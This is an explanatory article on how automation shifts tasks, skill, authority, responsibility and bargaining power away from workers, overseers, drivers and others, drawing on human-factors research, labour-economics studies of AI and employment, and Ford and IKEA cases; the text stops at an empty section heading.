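# Human displacement in automated systems: how workers, managers, overseers, drivers, consumers and publics lose position when machines take over tasks

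## What a person can lose when a machine takes over a task

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. Examples include power looms, autopilots and programs that score loan applications. Organisations automate because machines are often faster, cheaper, stronger or more exact than people, and because some work is dangerous or dull. The person who used to do the task usually still has some part in the work. A pilot with an autopilot still sits in the cockpit, and a loan officer with a scoring program still meets the applicant. But automation changes how much that person does, knows and is allowed to decide.

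Human displacement, in the broad sense, occurs when a person loses one or more parts of their position to a machine. Labour economists use the word more narrowly, to mean only the loss of tasks. The broad sense also includes people who keep their jobs and people, such as customers, who never had a job in the system.

### The five parts of a position

A person's position in a system has five parts. Tasks are the things the person does, and competence is the skill and information needed to do them well. Authority is the power to settle or change an outcome, and responsibility is the duty to answer for it, whether to an employer, a customer or a court. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose by refusing. This division is a working tool for comparing cases from different fields, and the literature has no agreed list. The parts also depend on one another.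 For example, a veto is of little use to someone who lacks the information to use it.

An insurance claims handler, for example, settles claims for water damage. She reads the file, rings the plumber if something looks odd, decides what to pay and signs the letter. Then her employer buys software that shows a suggested sum beside each claim. She still decides, and her tasks have barely changed, but she now sees a figure before she has formed her own.

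A year later the software drafts the whole decision, and she must approve it before it goes out. Her formal authority is unchanged, but she now checks settlements instead of working them out, she rings fewer plumbers, and her employer expects her to clear many more files a day. Her skill fades with disuse, and a recruit who arrives at this stage may never acquire it. Her bargaining power also falls, because training someone to approve drafts takes less time than training someone to settle claims.

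In the last version, the software issues each decision after 24 hours unless she objects, so a letter can reach a customer before she has opened the file. The letter may still carry her name, and when the customer complains, her manager comes to her. She has lost most of her tasks, some of her competence and bargaining power, and much of her authority, but has kept nearly all the responsibility. Policyholders may well be better off if the insurer now pays simple claims in a day instead of three weeks. The case is invented, and another employer could have reduced her responsibility along with her authority, or given her difficult claims to work on in the time saved. Her job title could stay the same in any of these cases, so it is poor evidence of what she has lost or kept.

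A person can also lose competence while their task stays the same. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with software that could push the nose down. Pilots kept the same duties and formal command of the aircraft, but neither they nor the airlines knew that the software existed. The manufacturer insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no new training, and Hollnagel and Dekker link that insistence to two fatal accidents.

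### The Fitts list and its critics

Engineers have long had to decide which jobs in a system to give to people and which to machines, a problem they call function allocation. The best-known answer is a list of eleven statements in Fitts and colleagues' *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report on the future of air traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited. Six statements concern things at which people appeared to surpass the machines of the day:

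- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively, from cases to a rule
- exercising judgement

The other five favour machines:

- responding quickly and applying great force with precision
- doing repetitive, routine work
- holding information briefly and then erasing it completely
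- reasoning deductively, which includes calculation
- doing many things at once

Read literally, the list amounts to a rule for automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the person. Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

Fitts and his colleagues were more careful than the nickname suggests. De Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that Fitts's group wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do. The group also urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge built a famous argument on this worry in 1983. By 1962 Fitts was calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

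The human half of Fitts's 1951 list has shrunk since. Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls the list "now well out of date". Respondents to a survey in de Winter and Hancock's *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (2015) judged that machines surpass people at detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts had credited to humans. De Winter and Dodou count machine learning as inductive reasoning, which removes another item. Nehemiah Jordan, an early critic, foresaw this in 1963, when he argued that machines can replace people to the extent that the two are comparable. Fitts had conceded much the same a year earlier, writing that if psychologists fully understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a device to perform it.

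Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the method itself, so updating the entries would not satisfy them. Asking who does what assumes that a machine can take over one piece of work and leave the rest unchanged. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms the practice around it and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They want designers to ask instead about people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

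Hollnagel and Dekker, for example, describe a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams who received new technology for monitoring patients on a heart-lung machine. Before each operation, staff had to plug in the cables, label every channel, zero the sensors and arrange the display, because otherwise they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call this arrangement the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time. This work did not exist until the equipment arrived, so a designer working from a list of existing functions would have had no reason to assign it to anyone.

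De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They treat it as a theory of what gets automated, and it does fairly well as one. Routine work tends to go to machines first, while diagnosis and planning stay with people for longer. They also complain that talk of cooperation between people and machines is hard to prove wrong and doesn't help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function. That is a fair complaint from a designer's point of view. For the people affected, though, the list is only a rough guide to which tasks they will lose, and it leaves out the skill, authority and responsibility of those who stay, which Dekker and Woods focus on.

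### Levels of automation

Automation comes in degrees. The standard description, from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. A machine can perform each function to a greater or lesser extent, so a system has a level of automation for each one rather than a single overall level. A weather radar, for instance, gathers information almost unaided but leaves the choice of route to the pilot.

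For choosing and acting, they use a ten-step scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. In paraphrase:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
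7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides.
10. It decides and acts on everything, ignoring the person.

The claims handler went from level 4 to level 5 and then to level 6.

Parasuraman and his co-authors intended the model to guide design. An engineer would choose a level of automation for each function by considering how it would affect the operator's workload, skill and situation awareness (knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what will happen next), and then weigh the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. They shared part of the critics' premise, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". But the guide depends on the link between levels of automation and human performance, and there is little evidence for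 that link outside the laboratory.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues concluded that more automation helps people in routine operation and hurts them when the automation fails. Only four of the experiments had tested anyone other than students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning examined those four alongside their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Three of the five studies showed no relation between the level of automation and routine performance. Performance rose with the level of automation in a study of airline pilots, and fell steeply (a rank correlation of −0.82) in a study of military staff working outside their speciality. Among the nuclear operators, situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

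There are only five studies, and the scoring is crude because it treats two levels as tied whenever the difference between them is not statistically significant. A small experiment will therefore tend to score zero whether or not the levels really differ. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the method themselves. Even so, these results give little help to a control room designer who wants to know which level will keep operators alert.

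Practitioners have had trouble with the scale too. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had written rigid levels into their cockpit policies and then dropped them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features in whatever combination suits the moment, and these combinations cannot be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. In the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, complains that her students hear "level five" and set out to design for it, although any one mission will mix several levels. The scale is still useful for describing who may do what, but it is a weak basis for predicting how well people will cope.

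### In, on and out of the loop

Law and policy mostly use a coarser vocabulary. A person is in the loop if he or she must act before each decision takes effect, and on the loop if the system acts by default while the person watches and may step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a test based on whether a decision would still come out if the person were removed. The person is a "gate" if it would not and a "switch" if it would. On the ten-step scale, the line falls between levels 5 and 6. If the claims handler does nothing, the customer gets no letter at level 5 but gets whatever the software wrote at level 6.

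A person in the loop does not necessarily have influence. A handler who approves every draft without reading it still counts as a gate by this test, and Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. Oversight is nominal when review exists formally but the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change outcomes. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers invite nominal oversight when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the process. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", because it rests on the old hope that adding a person will simply combine human strengths with the machine's.

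"Out of the loop" has two meanings. In policy, it describes a system whose decisions nobody is in a position to approve or stop, which Crootof and colleagues call "off the loop". In human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, it describes someone who has lost track of a process after watching it instead of running it. The slow or poor intervention that results is called the out-of-the-loop problem, and it can affect even a person who is formally on the loop.

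The same person can also hold different positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own detours unless the driver overrides them, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene. The driver may still have some control over the braking by setting its sensitivity in advance.

### Six groups and what they stand to lose

The claims handler began as a worker and ended as an overseer, someone who reviews or monitors a system's output. Automation also affects managers, when software takes over assigning and rating staff; drivers, when the car steers itself; consumers, who deal with a company's automated systems; and publics, the people who live under decisions that authorities make with such systems. The table gives the usual direction of change for each group. People most often keep responsibility. Some systems differ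 from the usual pattern, and bargaining power varies most because it depends on what alternatives people have.

| Group | Tasks | Competence | Authority | Responsibility | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Lose routine tasks; keep the irregular ones and may gain new ones | Lose skills they no longer practise; keep those still in use | Lose discretion over pace and method | Keep it for the quality of the work | Lose it where replacements are easy to find; keep it where skill is scarce |
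| Managers | Lose assigning, scheduling and rating; keep exceptions and explanations | Lose first-hand knowledge of staff; gain data | Lose discretion; keep the formal power to sign off | Keep it for results and for treatment of staff | Lose some where software does the co-ordinating |
| Overseers | Lose the work itself; keep checking it | Lose practice and situation awareness | Keep a formal veto; often lose the time to use it | Keep nearly all of it | Lose some as review becomes routine |
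| Drivers | Lose steering and speed control; keep watching the road | Lose practice and readiness | Keep the right to take over | Keep most of it while they must supervise | Professional drivers lose some; private motorists had little |
| Consumers | Lose dealings with staff; gain self-service work | Lose sight of how the company decides | Lose access to someone who can make an exception | Keep the burden of spotting and reporting errors | Lose it where rival firms use similar systems; keep it where they can switch |
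| Publics | Lose occasions to take part; keep voting and formal complaint | Lose notice of what officials use and how it works | Keep formal rights of appeal; lose some of their practical use | Keep the duty to comply and to contest mistakes | Lose influence over design; keep elections, courts and protest |

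## How workers lose tasks and gain new ones

When a machine takes over a worker's task, the worker may lose the job, move to another one, or stay and do different work. Labour economists analyse all three outcomes by counting tasks. Their narrow definition of displacement leaves out skill and authority, but it lets them work out when automation lowers the total employers pay for human work.

### The task model

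*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a range of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and selling. Either people or capital (machines and software) can do a task. The model ranks tasks by how much advantage people have over machines, with the greatest advantage at the top.

Machines can do every task up to a point I on the line, and firms use machines for those tasks because they cost less. Only people can do the tasks above I. Automation moves I up. The top of the line, N, moves up when someone creates a new task that suits people better than machines. The line has a fixed length, so each new task at the top replaces an old machine task at the bottom.

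Automation has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the loss of workers' tasks to machines, and it always reduces labour's share of value added (the value of firms' output minus the cost of the materials and services they buy). The productivity effect arises because cheaper machines let firms produce more, which raises demand for people in the remaining tasks. New tasks also have a productivity effect, as well as a reinstatement effect, in which people take up work that did not exist before. In the model, new tasks always raise both labour's share and the demand for labour.

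With the prices written in simplified form, the labour share s is:

s = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (r / w)^(1 − σ)]

Γ is the labour task content of production, roughly the share of tasks that people do. The effective wage, w, is the wage divided by a worker's productivity, and r is the corresponding price of capital. σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Automation lowers Γ, so it lowers the labour share, s, whatever the value of σ. In the simplest case, σ = 1, the price term equals 1 and s = Γ, so labour's share of income is the same as its share of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo use σ = 0.8 for American industries, which is fairly close to 1.

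Suppose production takes 100 equal tasks and people do 60 of them. They earn 60% of value added, so if value added is 100, the wage bill is 60. Firms then automate 10 of the human tasks. Labour's share falls to 50%, and value added must rise 20%, to 120, to keep the wage bill at 60. If 5 new human tasks then replace 5 machine tasks, people do 55 of the 100, and value added needs to be only 60 divided by 0.55, or about 9% above its original level.

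The more the machines save, the more output rises. If they do the 10 tasks for a fifth less than people did, total costs fall by about 2%, because those tasks made up a tenth of the total. The same resources then yield about 2% more output, and without new tasks the wage bill falls from 60 to about 51. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save this little "so-so technologies", and give the example of automated customer service, which replaced staff without doing the job especially well. On this account, workers lose more when the machines that replace them save little than when they save a lot. The saving is also larger where wages are high and labour is scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be why automation seems to have had better effects on labour demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States.

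The model treats the wage bill as a total, without dividing it between wages and the number of jobs or tracking individual workers. A programmer's new wages can offset a weaver's lost wages in the total, even though the weaver is no better off.

### Displacement and reinstatement in the United States

In the nineteenth-century United States, workers lost tasks in farming and gained new ones in industry. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of value added in agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. Industry, which used much more labour, was growing at the same time. Labour's share there rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890 as factories created new kinds of jobs, and total demand for labour went up.

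Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for the same effects in industry data from 1947 to 2017. For each industry, they worked out how far changes in wages and capital costs could explain the change in labour's share. They counted an unexplained fall as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement. The table gives the annual contributions to growth in the wage bill per head of population, leaving out two small effects.

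| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in wage bill per head | 2.5% | 1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

In the first period, displacement and reinstatement almost cancelled out, and pay grew with productivity. In the second, displacement sped up while reinstatement and productivity growth both slowed, and the wage bill per head hardly grew after 2000. The shift in tasks reduced labour demand by about 10% over those thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced it by about 30%.

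These estimates are residuals, so anything else that lowers labour's share can look like automation. Industries with more robots and more routine jobs showed larger shifts against labour, which supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's reading, but so did industries that moved work abroad. The method also assumes competitive markets, so if firms gained power to hold down wages or raise prices, some of the measured displacement has another cause. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not think the balance of the second period was inevitable. They argue that the US tax code, which subsidises equipment and taxes payrolls, may have encouraged firms to automate where the gains were small.

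### Young workers in exposed occupations

The industry figures stop in 2017, before most workplaces had generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The most detailed evidence since then comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow employment after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, according to GPA's payroll-industry report *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*.

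Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. Exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could greatly speed up, regardless of how much workers actually use one. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not displaced workers across the whole economy.

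Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from the fall in employment, and the rest from missed growth. The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and base pay has changed much less than employment.

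The kind of knowledge a job needs may explain part of the difference. Codified knowledge is what people write down and teach from books, such as the accounting rules for depreciating a machine. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, like an accountant's sense that a client's figures look wrong. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. A language model learns from text, so it substitutes most directly for what a new graduate knows. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work.

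Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. When they adjust for each firm's overall hiring, the results are in the same direction but depend more on the exact specification. Two findings support AI as a cause. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening well after interest rates peaked.

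Interest rates are the main rival explanation to AI. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal note that the US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Two studies they cite found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those two dates. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such influences, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. That timing fits AI better, because by then the models were much more capable and more firms were using them.

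Newer public data show a similar gap, though not in every version of the calculation. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a US government dataset built from administrative records. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by about 13% between 2022 and the end of 2025, while in other industries it rose by about 9%. The gap was 20%, compared with about 5% for workers aged 35 to 44.

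The second source is the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the American unemployment rate. Up to June 2025, it showed almost no decline for young workers in exposed occupations relative to older ones. Between July 2025 and September 2026, it showed a relative decline of about 12%, which came from growth elsewhere, since the number of young people in exposed occupations had barely changed. The estimate drops to 2%, too small to distinguish from zero, when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally.

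Meng and Chen also applied the same ranking of industries to earlier downturns. In the industries now most exposed to AI, young workers' employment fell relative to older workers' by about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after that of 2008–09, compared with 16% this time. Generative AI can't explain the first two declines. But in both earlier periods older workers in those industries lost jobs too, whereas their employment has recently held steady. The pattern is therefore good evidence that young people find it harder to get into these jobs, but much weaker evidence that AI is the reason.

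### How much the null results rule out

Several studies have found no clear effect of AI on employment. Mahoney and his co-authors report that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no unusual disruption across occupations. They concede in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one.

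Sample size is one reason for the disagreement with the payroll study. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, the household survey is much smaller than ADP's records, so researchers are less able to break it down by exposure to AI. The survey can easily miss a gap confined to people in their early twenties in certain occupations.

The Danish evidence is harder to attribute to noise. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of who uses AI chatbots at work to official records of pay and hours. They compared users with non-users, and workplaces that adopted the tools with others, before and after adoption. After two years, they could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%, even for heavy users and early-career jobs. Because the study measures actual use, it avoids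 the weakness of exposure scores. But two years is a short time, and AI systems have improved a lot since the first chatbots.

A study that finds no effect is informative only if it could have detected an effect of a plausible size. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), Meng and Chen estimate how large a plausible effect on jobs would be. Employed Americans spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026. They reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or a little over a third of an hour for each hour of use. If employers cut jobs to match every hour saved, which Meng and Chen call full conversion, an occupation whose workers use AI for 10% of their hours would lose roughly 3.5% of its jobs.

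Meng and Chen re-estimated two of the comparisons that had found no effect and asked how large a job loss would still be consistent with the data. For the Budget Lab comparison, the upper limit is 0.39 per unit of AI time. If employers had turned all the time AI saved into lost jobs, the loss would be 0.36. For a comparison by Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, the upper limit is 0.45 and the same loss would be 0.35. Losses that large could therefore have happened without either comparison clearly showing them. The calculation assumes that employment responds the same way in every occupation, and Meng and Chen made several of their choices after seeing the results.

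Even full conversion into job losses would be small at these levels of use, roughly 2% of working hours across the economy. The null results are good evidence against mass displacement up to mid-2026, but they are consistent with both no job losses from AI and the loss of about two jobs in every hundred.

European indicators are even less conclusive. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) examines an index that tracks the hiring of people with AI skills relative to all hiring. The index could rise because employers hire more people with AI skills or because they hire fewer people without them, and the publisher does not release the two counts needed to tell which. Across 24 to 27 European countries, a higher index was associated with slightly slower employment growth, but the data could reliably detect only effects at least 1.8 to 4.5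 times as large as the one observed.

A net effect near zero can also hide a good deal of movement, as it did in the United States between 1947 and 1987. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users changed occupations and reorganised their tasks while their pay and hours stayed the same. Old tasks may also disappear before new ones appear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work: Why Job Losses Show Up Before Job Creation* (2026) looks for this pattern across 84 industries. It estimates a loss in incumbent work and a gain in newer work, but both estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the sign of the estimate for incumbent work depends on how the industries are weighted.

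There is evidence of gains as well. Firms that bought AI services increased employment by 10% over the next two years, according to a study that Mahoney and his co-authors cite, although growing firms may be more likely to buy them. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) cites French evidence that adoption can raise employment on average, depending on how firms use the technology. In one large call centre, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices and less skilled staff. An employer with such a tool could hire more beginners, since they would become useful sooner.

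### Jobs not offered and jobs lost

An employer who wants fewer junior staff can dismiss some or stop recruiting. A hiring freeze protects current staff and puts the whole loss on people outside the firm. Nobody gets notice or redundancy pay, and no layoff enters the statistics. An applicant who never hears back cannot know whether the employer gave the work to software, chose someone else or ran short of money. According to Mahoney and his co-authors, human resources executives report that AI has led their firms to merge roles and avoid hiring more than to dismiss staff.

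A first job also gives a newcomer training and a path to promotion. Labour economists call such jobs "ports of entry", because employers use them to screen people and to fill higher posts from within. If employers increasingly want tacit knowledge but hire fewer beginners, fewer people will get the chance to learn it. A freeze on hiring beginners might then leave firms short of experienced staff ten years later, even if nobody loses a job today.

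The share of the recent decline that comes from reduced hiring is less certain than the payroll study suggests. Meng and Chen show that this share depends on whether one counts people who start a job and leave it within the same quarter. Separations account for about four fifths of young workers' relative loss in exposed industries if these short spells are counted, but reduced hiring accounts for about three fifths if they are not. The net loss is the same either way. The official data also do not show whether a separation was a dismissal, a resignation or the end of a contract.

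A 1993 study of Pennsylvania by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms had lasting losses of about 25% of their annual earnings. *Too fast to adjust* cites that study and several later ones that also found persistent losses. Much of a long-serving worker's skill is worth little outside one employer or industry, so a new job often pays less even when it comes quickly. Some people never return to work and instead go on disability benefits or retire early. Recent evidence on workers exposed to AI suggests that formal retraining can help people move to other work.

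Most of this research concerns ordinary closures and mass layoffs. Experienced workers in exposed occupations have so far kept their jobs, so the research describes what they could lose if they lose those jobs. Too few years have passed for there to be a comparable record of young people who could not get into an exposed occupation after 2022.

### Ford and IKEA

Ford learned how much it depended on experienced engineers after many of them had left. Charles Poon, its vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that AI given its design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* reports that Ford had not preserved these engineers' knowledge before they left, which limited what its AI tools could detect early in development. By mid-2024 recalls were costing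 Ford $4.8 billion a year, and in 2025 it set a record for the most recalls by any car maker in a single year.

Ford responded by adding 350 veteran engineers over three years. They run compulsory weekly design reviews, correct the AI tools and train younger colleagues, as Rogelberg (2026) describes in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*. Some of these tasks are new and exist because Ford uses AI. Ford then rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of initial quality, though it still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026.

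In a statement quoted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Some were former employees, and others came from suppliers. Ford has not said that it dismissed any of them to make way for AI, although many headlines described the company as rehiring people whom AI had replaced. It also credits AI with part of the improvement and now has more than 1,000 inspection cameras in 33 plants. The case fits the payroll study's distinction between codified and tacit knowledge, because much of what the veterans knew about how parts fail was not codified in the way the design requirements were.

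IKEA moved call-centre staff into new work as a chatbot took over some of their old tasks. Ingka, the group that runs most IKEA stores, introduced the chatbot, called Billie, in 2021 to answer routine customer questions. By June 2023 Ingka had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers, according to Cyprus Mail's *IKEA bets on remote interior design as AI changes sales strategy* (2023). Customers in Britain paid £25 for a video call of 45 to 60 minutes and a list of suggested products. Asked at the time whether AI would reduce the number of staff, Ingka manager Ulrika Biesert told reporters, "That's not what we're seeing right now", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

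Three years later, the company still presented this as its policy. *Inside Ikea's big bet on humans in the age of AI* (Zillman, 2026) describes a firm that is remaking its workforce instead of replacing it, and shows an employee in Helsingborg who solves difficult kitchen designs. Billie now helps 74% of the customers who use it, up from 47% in its first two years, according to the trade site CX Today. In the task model's terms, the call-centre workers lost one set of tasks to a machine and gained another in the same firm, so they did not have to look for a new employer.

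The new work has to bring in enough money to last, and the figures are mixed. PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* reports that Ingka's remote sales channel took €1.3 billion in the 2022 financial year, or 3.3% of Ingka's total sales, and that the company aimed to reach 10% by 2028. CX Today reports that the remote sales centres brought in €1.25 billion in the latest financial year, up from €1.08 billion the year before. If the two sources measure the same thing, the channel has recovered from a dip but has not grown since 2022. The figures don't show how many of the 8,500 call agents still work as advisers, or whether they earn more than they did answering routine calls.

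## How operators become monitors and lose skill

Many workers whose tasks go to a machine stay on to look after it. After a computer takes over the valves in a chemical plant, for example, the operators watch the system and step in if it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this job can be harder than the old one, and that automation takes away the practice people need to do it.

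### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries, where operators keep variables such as temperature and pressure at their proper values. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators can end up with an arbitrary set of duties and little support for doing them. They also have to cope with the designer's own errors, which Bainbridge thought could be a major source of trouble.

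The operator's remaining duties are usually to check that the automatic system is working and, if it is not, to call someone more experienced or take over.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and it settles quickly, whereas under a beginner it swings above and below the target. The finer parts of this skill, such as judging when and how far to move a control, fade without practice, so a former expert who now only monitors may have become a beginner again. This operator has to wait to see what each adjustment does. If a reading then looks wrong, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or a bad adjustment.

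The operator also needs to work out what has gone wrong. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge thought that operators could build up the knowledge needed to diagnose faults only by running a plant and seeing the results. Many of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and she reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills". Later generations of operators would not have that experience.

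Someone who controls a process keeps a mental picture of it that includes predictions and decisions as well as current readings. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring has no such picture when they need to act, and may have little time to form one. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had a few minutes after their autopilot disconnected in 2009, and the driver of an automated car may have only seconds.

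These losses matter most when conditions are abnormal, which is usually when an operator has to take over. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but is likely to be the opposite. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so nobody sees a trend until the process is beyond control.

Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge held that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require operators to log readings, but people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

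Bainbridge's most far-reaching point is about computers that make decisions, which employers install because they decide faster than people, consider more factors and apply the criteria more exactly. A person therefore can't check in real time that such a computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable, using the same human judgement that the employer thought inadequate. She called this "an impossible task". It is impossible if checking means doing the work again, but some bad decisions are easy to spot. A lorry driver can't calculate a route as fast as a navigation program, but can see when a route leads down a flight of steps.

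Bainbridge considered such a job one of the worst, because it is very boring, carries great responsibility, and gives the person no chance to acquire or keep the abilities it demands. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

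### Vigilance and complacency

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied lapses of attention at the request of Britain's Royal Air Force in the 1940s. In his Clock Test, a stand-in for a radar display, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It also appears in more realistic tasks. When 52 people watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours, they became slower to notice changes.

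A 10% fall is much smaller than Bainbridge's word "impossible" implies. Mackworth's volunteers still noticed almost as many signals as they had at the start. But the fall is serious where a single missed signal could cause an accident.

Doing other tasks at the same time has a larger effect on what monitors miss. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with a simple flight simulation. Forty people each did four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand, managed fuel, and had to catch any malfunctions that an automatic routine missed. For some people the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught, stayed constant at a high or low level. For others it alternated between the two every ten minutes.

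After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well whether or not the reliability varied. They could therefore see the failures, but they looked less often when they had other tasks and the automation behaved consistently. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency.

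In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. They also linked it to situations where several tasks compete for a person's attention. Employers who expect workers to take on other tasks while overseeing an automated system therefore make them more likely to monitor it poorly.

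"Complacency" is a loaded word for this behaviour, because it makes sense to look less often at something that seldom needs attention, especially when looking too often interferes with other tasks. Whether someone is checking too little depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm a missed failure does. The 1993 experiments showed that people miss more failures when the machine's reliability is constant, but did not establish how often they should have checked.

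### Situation awareness

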